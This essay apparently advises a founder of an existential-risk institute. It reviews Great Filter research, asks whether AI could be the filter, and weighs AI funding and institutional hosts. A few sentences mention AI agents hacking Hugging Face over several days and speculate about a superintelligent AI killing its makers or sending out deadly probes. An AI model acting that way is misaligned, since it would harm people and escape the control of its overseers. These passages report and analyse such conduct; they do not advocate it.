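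In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) chose four steps in advance and estimated how long each would usually take. The steps were the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a probability for each possible answer and revises these using evidence. They first treated every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They then compared each possibility with the fossil dates. Because nobody lives on the planets where a step failed, they corrected the comparison by dividing by the chance that all the steps would finish in time.

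| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

The remaining 89 per cent of the probability is on chances below one in 10²⁴, at which we would probably be alone in the observable universe. The fossil dates are inconsistent with very fast steps but consistent with arbitrarily slow ones, because any planet with observers would show much the same timetable however slow the steps were.

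The result therefore depends heavily on how slow the researchers' starting assumptions allow a step to be. In a version with three steps, someone who gives even 10 per cent probability to the chance of intelligence being better than one in ten must assume that no step usually takes more than about 40 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think biologists know far too little to justify such a limit. But finding a second, independent origin of life would show that this step is not extremely rare, as would evidence that life began within five million years of Earth becoming habitable.

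The Earth scientists Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose, in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, that there may be no hard steps. On their account, complex cells, animals and humans could each evolve only after Earth's surface environment had become suitable for them, which is why humans appeared late. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out. They present their proposal as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

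Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which two steps had to wait for high oxygen levels. It made fast steps more likely but still put more than 60 per cent of the probability on chances below one in 10¹². This only partly answers Mills and colleagues, because it relies on the same very wide starting range.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds delays to the hard steps model. Bacteria probably began releasing oxygen about half a billion years before it built up in the air. Complex cells then took more than a billion years to give rise to large animals. With these delays, the model suggests only two or three hard steps. Watson's main candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells. He predicts that telescopes may find planets with atmospheres like that of the early Earth, but probably none with an atmosphere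 like today's. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes the genetic code and symbolic language as candidates.

Fewer hard steps need not mean a smaller filter, since three equal steps could explain Hanson's whole factor of 10²² if each cut the odds about 20-million-fold. The proposal by Mills and colleagues has more serious consequences, because if beings like us evolve reliably once a planet is ready for them, then either suitable planets are very rare or more of the filter lies ahead. Mills and colleagues would add a third possibility, that we have searched too little of the sky to expect to have found aliens.

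### How far a civilisation would spread

The size of the filter also depends on how easily a civilisation could expand. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of FHI argued that a civilisation able to collect most of its star's energy could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They estimated that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's output, assuming much better automation than we have today. Millions of galaxies are close enough that probes from them could have reached us by now. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, the filter has to account for the absence of visitors from all of those galaxies as well as from our own.

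Hanson and colleagues modelled rapid expansion with three unknowns. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls and gives them up only to another grabby civilisation. The first unknown is the number of hard steps, which determines how quickly the chance of such a civilisation appearing rises with time. The second is the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, which they estimate from the date humanity appeared, assuming that date is typical. The third is the speed of expansion. If it were slow, we should see large altered regions in the sky. Civilisations expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after they became visible, so few observers would see them coming.

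The model is meant to explain why humans have appeared so early. Small stars can last for trillions of years, and if their planets stay habitable for that long, most civilisations should arise far in the future. Under the paper's assumptions, fewer than one per cent would appear as early as we have. Grabby civilisations set a deadline, because once they have filled the universe, no empty part is left for others to evolve in. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

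The implications for our own future depend on how many civilisations stay quiet, meaning that they never become grabby. The more quiet civilisations there are for each grabby one, the lower the chance that any given civilisation becomes grabby. Hanson and colleagues assume that quiet civilisations last a million years on average. On that assumption, the chance of becoming grabby must be below about one in 10,000 for even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy, and below about one in 10 million for one to be active there now. A signal from a neighbour would therefore be evidence that our own chance of expanding is low.

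Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a different explanation for our early date. They predict that red dwarfs, which are small, long-lived stars, are more than 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than the Sun. If so, we are not as early as we seem. We might still be among the first tenth of civilisations, but we would hardly need a deadline to explain that. Observations of planets around red dwarfs could weaken or strengthen the case for grabby aliens even if they detected no aliens.

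### What survival says about past disasters

Natural disasters may also be part of the filter, and Earth's geological record can help estimate how common they are. But nobody can find a record of a disaster that killed everything on their own planet. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, named this gap and argued that it leads people to underestimate the danger.

In their main example, each period has a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 planets, 50 have no eruption in a given period, while life survives an eruption on 5 and dies out on 45. Only 5 of the 55 planets that still have life, or one in 11, had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that rate.

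Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that we should not correct our estimates. Survivors have two pieces of evidence, the number of eruptions and the fact that life survived, and the original argument neglects survival as evidence about the danger. Suppose geologists find 10 eruptions in 110 periods and want to know whether the true chance per period is one in 2 or one in 11. If they take survival for granted, the count favours one in 2 by about 840,000 to 1. But life is much more likely to survive 110 periods if eruptions are rare, and this favours one in 11 by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour one in 11, the same rate as the simple count gives, by more than 10¹⁸ to 1.

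Thomas also imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can trust the simple count because she could have discovered that life on Earth had died out. An Earthling who knows the same facts about the eruptions has no reason to reach a different estimate.

The answer depends on how the sample was chosen. Thomas compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher looks for centenarians, their survival is not evidence for or against the diet, because he would have found some anyway. If he picks people at random when they are young and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence for the diet. A defender of the shadow can say that we resemble the centenarians, because with enough planets, some will produce observers however dangerous the universe is, and we were bound to find ourselves on one of those. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the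 physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by estimating the rate of cosmic disasters from the dates at which habitable planets form, instead of from Earth's survival.

The dispute also affects the hard-steps results, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide by the chance of success in much the same way. Whether they are right to do so depends on what, if anything, we can infer from our own existence.

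### If microbes turned up on Mars

Bostrom's hope that Mars is sterile shows how much this matters. Suppose, as in the earlier funding example, that there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the filter lies ahead, and that if life starts easily, a search of Mars has a 10 per cent chance of finding microbes that evolved there independently.

If the filter is ahead, life does start easily, so the chance of finding microbes is 10 per cent. If it is behind us, it might be the origin of life or a later step such as complex cells. Give these two possibilities equal weight. Martian microbes are practically impossible in one case and have a 10 per cent chance in the other, which makes 5 per cent overall. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these chances:

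1/4 × (0.10 / 0.05) = 1/2

Finding microbes would raise the chance that the filter lies ahead from 20 to 33 per cent. The rise is limited because microbes would rule out only the origin of life as the filter, and other past steps might still be the filter. The funder in the earlier example would still switch programmes, since their threshold is about 27 per cent.

Fossils of a vertebrate-like animal would be much worse news. If only 5 per cent of the possible past filters come after that stage, and the search is otherwise the same, the odds of a filter ahead rise twentyfold, which makes its probability 83 per cent. A search that found no life would reduce the probability only from 20 per cent to about 19, because most such searches would fail even if life started easily. Any microbes found must also have evolved independently of life on Earth. Rocks may carry bacteria between planets, so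 Martian relatives of Earth's bacteria would be little evidence of how often life begins.

So far the calculation has left out the fact that we exist. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to a hypothesis if it implies more observers in our situation. More civilisations reach our stage if the filter is ahead of us, because a past filter stops most of them earlier. If 1,000 times as many reach it, the rule multiplies the original odds of a future filter by 1,000, to 250 to 1.

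The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some chosen group. If the group contains only civilisations at our stage, all its members are in our position on either hypothesis, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. But the group might also include everyone in an expanding civilisation. Suppose both hypotheses lead to one such civilisation of the same enormous size. A randomly chosen observer is then about 1,000 times more likely to be at our stage if the filter is ahead, and the odds again become 250 to 1.

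| Rule | Chance that the filter is ahead, before the search | After finding microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, only civilisations at our stage | 20% | 33% |
| Self-sampling, expanding civilisations included | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Self-indication | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* uses the self-indication assumption to argue that most of the filter is probably ahead of us, even if the past and future steps look equally hard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would greatly weaken their own result, but they set it aside because its consequences are so strange. It makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain without any astronomical evidence, and it can favour a bizarre theory merely because it predicts enough people.

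Another reply, Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, draws on interviews with Carl Shulman. It accepts the self-indication assumption but disputes what Grace infers from it. An expanding civilisation might run simulations containing huge numbers of people with experiences like ours. The assumption would then favour hypotheses in which such civilisations exist, and Grace's argument would lose its force. This reply depends on a guess that anyone would run these simulations.

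In this example, the choice of rule affects the estimate far more than microbes on Mars would. It raises the estimate from 20 per cent to over 99, and we can't find out which rule is right by sending a space probe. An institute on the filter would therefore need philosophers of probability as well as people who understand planets and cells.

### Could AI be the filter?

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed AI as the filter in a 2024 paper. He suggested that civilisations develop superintelligent AI before they have settled other planets, while a single disaster can still destroy them. They might then be detectable for less than 200 years, which would fit the failure of searches to find signals. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) had already put the question to the intelligence community. *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra,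 2026) cites Garrett's paper as an example of current interest in the idea.

The main objection, which Grace had already raised in 2010, is that an AI able to destroy its makers would probably spread through space for energy and materials, and astronomers would see its expansion instead of theirs. The same objection applies to Bostrom's calculating device the size of a solar system.

An AI disaster could still be a filter if nothing survived to expand. For example, AI might help people wipe themselves out in a war, or it might kill its makers and then break down without them. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that the Fermi paradox would remain even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves.

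A surviving AI might also expand without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that the filter may lie at the transition from a single-planet civilisation to a self-extending, AI-run industry in space. If such an industry were quiet, a lack of visible engineering might not mean a lack of expansion. Wilman and colleagues discuss a more violent possibility, in which a superintelligent AI sends out "deadly probes" that could silence other civilisations, though the probes would have to have left Earth alone so far.

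Two other papers look for the filter elsewhere. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence itself may be the filter, because each major ability it gives a species brings a matching danger. It acknowledges that this is speculative. Humans are the only example, and they have not died out. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes that intelligent species may slowly disappear as their populations fall, and argues that even a remote possibility of this makes it a candidate for the filter. But a small group that kept having large families could eventually replace everyone else.

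The objection to AI as a filter doesn't show that AI is safe. An AI that killed everyone on Earth and then filled the galaxy would be as deadly to us as one that stayed on Earth. The absence of visible AI disasters elsewhere isn't reassuring either, because if very few civilisations have reached our stage, there have been very few chances for one to happen.

### Whether an answer would help

Even a small part of the filter would be serious if it lay ahead. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson takes the whole filter to be at least 20 orders of magnitude. He calculates that if a tenth of that is still to come, which is at least a factor of 100, our chance of starting a wave of colonisation is below one per cent.

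Shulman (2012) objects in *Future filter fatalism* that other civilisations presumably tried the same precautions, so we may not be able to use this knowledge. The paper begins with a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting for him. His decision to flee is a sign that he has chosen the wrong city.

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reached our stage and each adopted a plan that gave it a one in ten chance of expanding. The chance that none succeeded would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If no civilisation has expanded, then few reached our stage, few adopted the plan, or the plan does not work.

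The first two possibilities leave some hope. If few civilisations got this far, most of the filter is behind us and ordinary precautions may be enough. If few adopted the plan, we can learn little from their fate about whether it works. The practical advice would be to look for precautions that other civilisations are unlikely to have tried, but this is hard to follow because we know of only one civilisation and can't tell which of its features are unusual.

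The EA Forum entry's reply, that even an unbeatable filter would be a reason to spend money differently, still holds. But present results give a funder little reason to change course. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, the silence provides almost no evidence about our chances of survival, so estimates of the danger from pandemics, weapons or AI must rest on direct evidence. The silence would be strong evidence if the self-indication assumption is right, but few funders are likely to base their budgets on an unsettled rule of reasoning. The discoveries most likely to change their minds, such as life on Mars, oxygen-rich planets or an alien signal, will probably come from space agencies and observatories. An institute would need only a handful of researchers to work out in advance how far each discovery should change the odds.

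## Deciding how much of the work should be on AI

An institute that studies existential risk in general has to decide how much of its effort to spend on AI. FHI began with other subjects and made AI one of its main ones. CSER studied AI alongside several other risks, MIRI worked almost entirely on AI, and a training programme for AI safety researchers grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. A founder in 2026 faces a different choice, because donors now give far more to AI safety than to most other catastrophic risks, while AI companies and governments control most of what technical research needs.

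AI is a doubtful candidate for the great filter, so the case for working on it has to rest on direct evidence about the technology.

### How FHI came to work on AI

FHI spent its first years mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg, three interests gradually emerged: technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic and existential risks, and methods for thinking about such uncertain subjects. AI had no special place among them. It was one of several topics at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke.

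By about 2010 FHI was winding down its work on enhancement. Academics had settled into fixed positions on the ethics, and the subject seemed likely to matter less in the coming years than AI or a global catastrophe. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. He found that the danger from systems far more intelligent than people, especially systems able to improve themselves, was a deeper problem than he had expected. The chapter became a long research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

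FHI had started to change well before the book came out. A study group discussed the drafts and wrote papers. In 2011 and 2012 FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as its first technical AI safety researchers. In January 2011 it held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first specifically about AI, and participants received an early manuscript of the book. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new. FHI held a second Winter Intelligence Conference in December 2012, alongside an established conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

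Many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Partly in response, FHI's researchers began to publish at AI conferences. They studied how to keep an AI system isolated, how to design one that lets people interrupt or correct it, and how a system might learn what people value. They did not all agree about the danger. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that many specialised AI services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence without requiring a single agent that pursues its own goals.

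Some of these researchers had more influence after they left. Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Ough reports that every major large language model now depends on this method. The method also made the models more useful as products, so its overall effect on the danger from AI is hard to judge. Owain Evans helped create a test of truthfulness that major developers still use. Katja Grace, with Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts.

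FHI then took up governance. Even a complete technical solution would fail if the people building AI did not use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled how this might happen if competing teams are in a winner-takes-all race, where they may sacrifice safety for speed. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program. It became FHI's largest team, then left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

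### FHI's rule for choosing topics

In 2016 FHI published its rule for choosing topics on its website. Its researchers would pursue a question if it met three conditions:

- It is critically important for humanity's future.
- Other people unduly neglect it.
- The researchers have some idea of how to find an answer, or at least a useful new insight.

Because of the second condition, the right choice depends on what others are doing, so it can change from year to year. AI safety met all three conditions in 2011, when FHI was unusual in thinking that AI might transform the world fairly soon.

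Alongside this rule, FHI had a habit of handing topics on. Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse, where staff would take up a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract good people to it, and leave it to others once it was established. For example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers on an FHI project, produced the widely cited estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs, and another Oxford programme continued that work. FHI also studied whether insurers were taking a shared risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models, and later passed this research to a collaboration with a different Oxford institute.

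FHI was slower to stop working on AI. GovAI left because of restrictions at Oxford, not because FHI had decided its job was done, and technical AI safety remained a signature topic at FHI long after other organisations had taken it up. A founder who adopts FHI's rule should therefore apply it to existing projects as well as new ones.

### Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford

Early in 2025 CSER had a full-time team of fourteen and still described four areas of research: biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and how to manage extreme technological risk in general. Its results were similarly varied, and included workshops at the Vatican that contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change.

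Much of CSER's effect on AI safety came through meetings and new organisations. It helped organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter from thousands of research leaders supporting work on safe and beneficial AI. Its offshoot, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, focused entirely on AI. Both centres are now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER's *Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists several affiliates and former staff, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's former executive director, who runs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme. Having a specialised centre nearby probably made it easier for CSER to stay broad as interest in AI grew.

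MIRI's history shows that an institute devoted to AI still has to choose its work. According to Longterm Wiki, MIRI was founded in 2000 to speed up AI development and turned to the risks in 2005, though the site is machine-compiled and weak evidence on such details. MIRI (2025) describes its main work up to about 2022 as technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now campaigns for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI.

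MIRI now aims its work mostly at politicians and the public. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which also covers jobs and privacy to try to reach readers who do not yet worry about extinction. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. It still supports a little technical alignment research.

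MIRI's new direction was financially risky because the institute did not know how many of its old donors would support it. Its late 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of a $6 million target. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two later gifts worth $12.9 million, which helped to roughly triple its reserves.

The Stanford initiative began with a programme on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Founders Pledge describes an undergraduate course called "Preventing Human Extinction", reading groups, and ten-week summer fellowships run jointly with FHI. One fellow studied the nuclear hotline, and another tried to forecast how quickly AI might advance after reaching a critical point.

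The initiative's most visible offshoot is ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a two-month programme in which students researched AI alignment under a mentor. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $195,000 to work with the initiative on the programme. It gave about five times as much for the second group of students, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*. The programme now included talks and workshops, and introduced students to alignment researchers in Berkeley. From the third group onwards, Open Philanthropy also funded it through another charity, AI Safety Support.

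| Stage of MATS | Open Philanthropy's grants | Organisations involved |
|---|---|---|
| First group (November 2021) | $195,000 | BERI and the Stanford initiative |
| Second group (April 2022) | $1,008,127 | BERI and the Stanford initiative |
| Third group (November 2022) | $3,585,268 | BERI, AI Safety Support and the Stanford initiative |
| Fourth group (June 2023) | $1,669,782 | BERI, AI Safety Support and the Stanford initiative |
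| Next grants | $2,641,368 | BERI and AI Safety Support |
| Programmes 6.0 and 7.0 | $3,382,029 | MATS Research |

After June 2023 Open Philanthropy no longer named the Stanford initiative as a partner, and by the last grant in the table MATS was a separate organisation. Ryan Kidd, the co-founder and chief executive of MATS, had earlier done alignment research for the initiative. In 2026 MATS offers twelve weeks of research in Berkeley or London, and fellows can apply for funding for a further six to twelve months. The initiative continued to cover more than AI, and its 2026 symposium included sessions on biodefence.

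### How donors divide their money

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives figures that cover technical AI safety, security and efforts to build up the field in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, has the best breakdown for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which also supports work on catastrophic risks. The post sorts 89 recommended organisations by subject.

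| Funder and year | AI | Biosecurity | Other catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | Not given |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | Not given |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far | Not given |
| SFF, 2025 | $29.4 million | $2.6 million | $0.16 million |

AI received about 86 per cent of SFF's money, and catastrophic risks other than AI and biology received less than half of one per cent. A further $2.1 million went to a mixture of other causes. Some organisations work on more than one subject, so the author took the midpoint between a low and a high estimate. The figure for the other catastrophic risks is the least certain, with a low estimate of $30,000 and a high estimate of $292,000.

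Whether AI is crowding out other risks depends on the funder. Coefficient Giving's spending on biosecurity more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, growing at almost the same rate as its spending on AI. The post's author believes that SFF's earlier rounds gave a larger share to nuclear risk, resilience to disasters of all kinds, and research comparing different causes. The author also saw many earlier grantees turn mainly to AI within a year or two. This is an impression, since the post doesn't break down earlier years as carefully.

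There are fewer figures on staff. At the start of 2026, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons. It had also helped to launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy. There seems to be no reliable count of how researchers, as opposed to grantmakers, divide their time between risks. The funding figures leave out governments and companies, so they reflect the preferences of an institute's likely donors, not total world spending.

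### The case for concentrating on AI

Coefficient Giving argues that AI may transform the world within the next few years and that the world is not ready. It cites rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, and unprecedented revenue growth at AI companies. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money given now is worth more than the same money in two years. Coefficient Giving is uncertain about the timing but thinks most of the work would be worthwhile even if AI advanced more slowly.

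Earlier research at FHI supports part of this argument. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to set an upper limit on the yearly chance that a natural disaster will drive humanity extinct. Sandberg thinks their work makes a strong case that human-made dangers are greater. This is a good reason to study new technology before asteroids, but it doesn't show that AI deserves more attention than other human-made dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

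AI might also make other dangers worse. In its 2026 call for proposals on biosecurity, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to obtain new biological weapons. An institute with expertise in AI could then help with biological risk too, if it also employed people who understand biology.

Concentrating on AI also has a practical advantage. Ten researchers who all work on AI can check one another's work and specialise in different parts of the problem, whereas ten spread evenly over five subjects would each have only one colleague in their subject.

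### The case for breadth

FHI's second condition now counts against much of AI safety, because other people no longer neglect it. A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a problem brings the same proportional progress. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to

importance of the problem / money already spent on it

where importance includes how readily money can reduce the danger. In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on AI as on biosecurity. By this measure, an extra dollar does more good on AI only if AI is more than 5.4 times as important. Someone who thought AI ten times as important would still choose AI. At SFF, however, AI received about 180 times as much as the other catastrophic risks, and far fewer people would think that AI outweighs all of them by so much.

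The calculation is crude because it treats one funder's grants as all the money in the field. A very small field may also lack people who could use more money well. Donors can still find specific gaps. Founders Pledge notes that funders have put enormous effort into preventing nuclear war and far less into limiting the damage if deterrence fails. It granted $400,000 to two American institutions to work on limiting the damage. That is about 0.1% of the $352 million in AI grants that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

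Breadth might also help an institute notice dangers that nobody has yet thought of, which matters especially for the great filter. FHI's discovery of the dangers of AI is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Bostrom found the subject larger than expected while writing about existential risk in general, but MIRI, which started out working on AI itself, had turned to those dangers years earlier.

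The COVID-19 pandemic offers better evidence. FHI had kept a biosafety team while its work on AI expanded, and early in 2020 the team warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. They also contributed to a study of which government measures had slowed the virus. The study became one of the ten most widely referenced papers ever published in *Science*. If FHI had moved everyone to AI after *Superintelligence*, it could hardly have responded so quickly.

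The case for AI and the case for breadth partly address different questions: the first is about how large and urgent the danger is, and the second is about what one more institute would add. A founder can believe that AI is the greatest danger of the century and still conclude that the next researcher should work on something else. That conclusion depends on whether there is still useful work on AI that a small institute could do and others would not.

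### What a small outside institute can still add

A new institute would struggle to compete in technical research on the latest models, because it would need access to them, a lot of computing power and salaries that can attract experienced engineers. AI companies have all of these, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have some of them. Even the leading independent groups are no longer small. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on technical safety, and the funder approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

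Theory depends less on equipment. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to establish an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A new institute could contribute to theory if it had someone of comparable ability, but without such a person it would gain little from low computing costs.

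Independence is a more general advantage. A company has an interest in the result of any inquiry into its own models. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an outside investigation. Outsiders can also recommend policies that would end AI companies' main business. MIRI's governance team compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and judged that only a worldwide halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It now wants to work out the practical steps, such as how inspectors could verify what people are using AI chips for.

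Companies sometimes take positions on such questions. MIRI reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came out in June 2026 in favour of keeping open the option of slowing or temporarily halting the most advanced AI work. Drafting a treaty to enforce a halt goes much further than supporting the option, and outside institutes have done more of that kind of work.

Other groups have found narrower subjects. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes plans to expand in Washington and to train people for careers beyond research and policy. ALTER (2026) works mainly on AI standards and evaluations and does some biosecurity work. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR is seeking only $400,000 to complete its 2026 target budget, so useful work in this area need not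 cost tens of millions.

The closest match for an institute on the great filter is probably Forethought, a charity that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) seeks $3.9 million for work on AI-enabled coups, the rights of digital beings and the governance of space. Researchers on the filter already model how fast a civilisation could spread and what other civilisations would see. They could ask how AI would change those estimates, or who should control the first self-copying probes.

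They could also study how to design a halt to AI development that is hard to break but possible to end. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation. A halt of a few decades would hardly affect humanity's chance of eventually expanding, but one that nobody could lift might eliminate that chance. The question is important, needs no access to the latest models, and is close to the institute's other work. A founder would need to check whether MIRI, Forethought or anyone else had already answered it.

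AI is now too large a subject for a founder to accept or reject as a whole, so FHI's three conditions work better when applied to single projects. Training current models to behave well is important, but many researchers already work on it, whereas few study how AI could affect interstellar expansion. On this approach, an institute with ten researchers might begin with two or three on AI questions that overlap with the rest of its programme. That number is a judgement, and the founder should change it if the institute finds a neglected AI problem that its staff are unusually well placed to solve.

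The founder will also face financial pressure to do more on AI. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind is looking for people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects, and SFF's grantees have already moved towards work that funding is available for. Some posts should therefore have funding restricted to other subjects. If the AI team outgrows the rest of the institute, it could become a separate organisation, as MATS did, or a neighbouring centre like the one at Cambridge.

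## Choosing a host: university, independent charity, government or company

A host is the larger legal body that employs an institute's staff and holds its money. It may be a university, a government department or a company. An institute can also do without a host by registering as a charity and employing people itself. A host's name and offices are useful, but its control over contracts and bank accounts matters more. In its last years, FHI could not fully spend a large grant because the university faculty that hosted it had stopped it from hiring.

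The field has examples of seven arrangements.

| Model and example | Who employs the staff | Who holds the money | Speed of hiring | Standing it lends | Who sets the agenda | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single university faculty (FHI) | University | University, through the faculty | Slow, then frozen from 2020 | The university's name | The institute, within limits set by funders and appointment panels | Faculty |
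| Cross-faculty body (CSER) | University | University | One researcher to eight within a year of the first big grant | The university's name and links to many disciplines | The centre and its funders | University |
| Programme in an established centre (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative) | University | University, through the centre | Immediate for people already there, slow for new posts | The university's name and the centre's contacts | Its faculty directors | The centre or the university |
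| Independent charity (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute) | The charity | The charity | As fast as its money and board allow | Only what it earns | Its director and board | Its board, or donors who stop giving |
| Service charity for university groups (BERI) | The charity for some staff, the university for others | The charity, for gifts made through it | Fast for visitors and support staff | Little, but the group keeps its university's name | The university group | The university can close the group, and the charity can end its help |
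| State body (UK AI Security Institute) | Government | Government | Depends on civil service rules | Official authority | Ministers and officials | Ministers |
| Unit of a company (Anthropic Institute) | Company | Company | Fast: about 30 people at launch, mostly from existing teams | Inside knowledge, weakened by the company's interest in the results | Company, in consultation with its trust | Company |

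The entries on hiring are the least certain, since hosts rarely publish how long an appointment takes.

### One faculty and a patron: FHI

FHI dealt with two parts of Oxford that had different powers. According to Sandberg, the James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School, supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016. Under its director, Ian Goldin, the School also pressed its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, and it supported policy work abroad when they had a good answer. But the Faculty of Philosophy controlled FHI's appointments and contracts.

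This made it hard to build a team from several disciplines. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed work that conventional academics could recognise. It was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. An institute on the great filter would want geologists and astronomers as well as philosophers, and would face this obstacle from its first few appointments.

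Grant administration was also slow. FHI once needed 308 emails to get a small grant paid into its account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant of 2018 required far more administration, because FHI needed to hire many people to use it. The faculty had little capacity for this, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Much of the grant remained unspent when the faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. As the employer, the university had the power to close the institute, even though the patron had paid for most of its first decade.

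FHI still gained much from being at Oxford. From 2018 it offered scholarships to doctoral students already at the university, which brought in people from law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Its researchers spoke at the UK Parliament and the United Nations, where an unknown charity might have struggled to get a hearing. Bostrom wrote in a 2018 poem that the institute's "unusual proclivities" were "shielded from ridicule" at Oxford. This protection mattered most in the early years, when few people took existential risk seriously. An institute on existential risk probably needs it less today, but one on the great filter might still need it.

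A philosophy faculty can host an institute on technology, despite FHI's experience. Oxford's still hosts the Institute for Ethics in AI, according to *About the Institute*. The institute works across philosophy, law, social science and computer science, and compares its purpose to the part philosophers played in developing medical ethics. Philosophers would recognise this as an extension of their subject. Much of FHI's later work was in biosafety, machine learning and forecasting, which a philosophy faculty is less well equipped to judge or recruit for.

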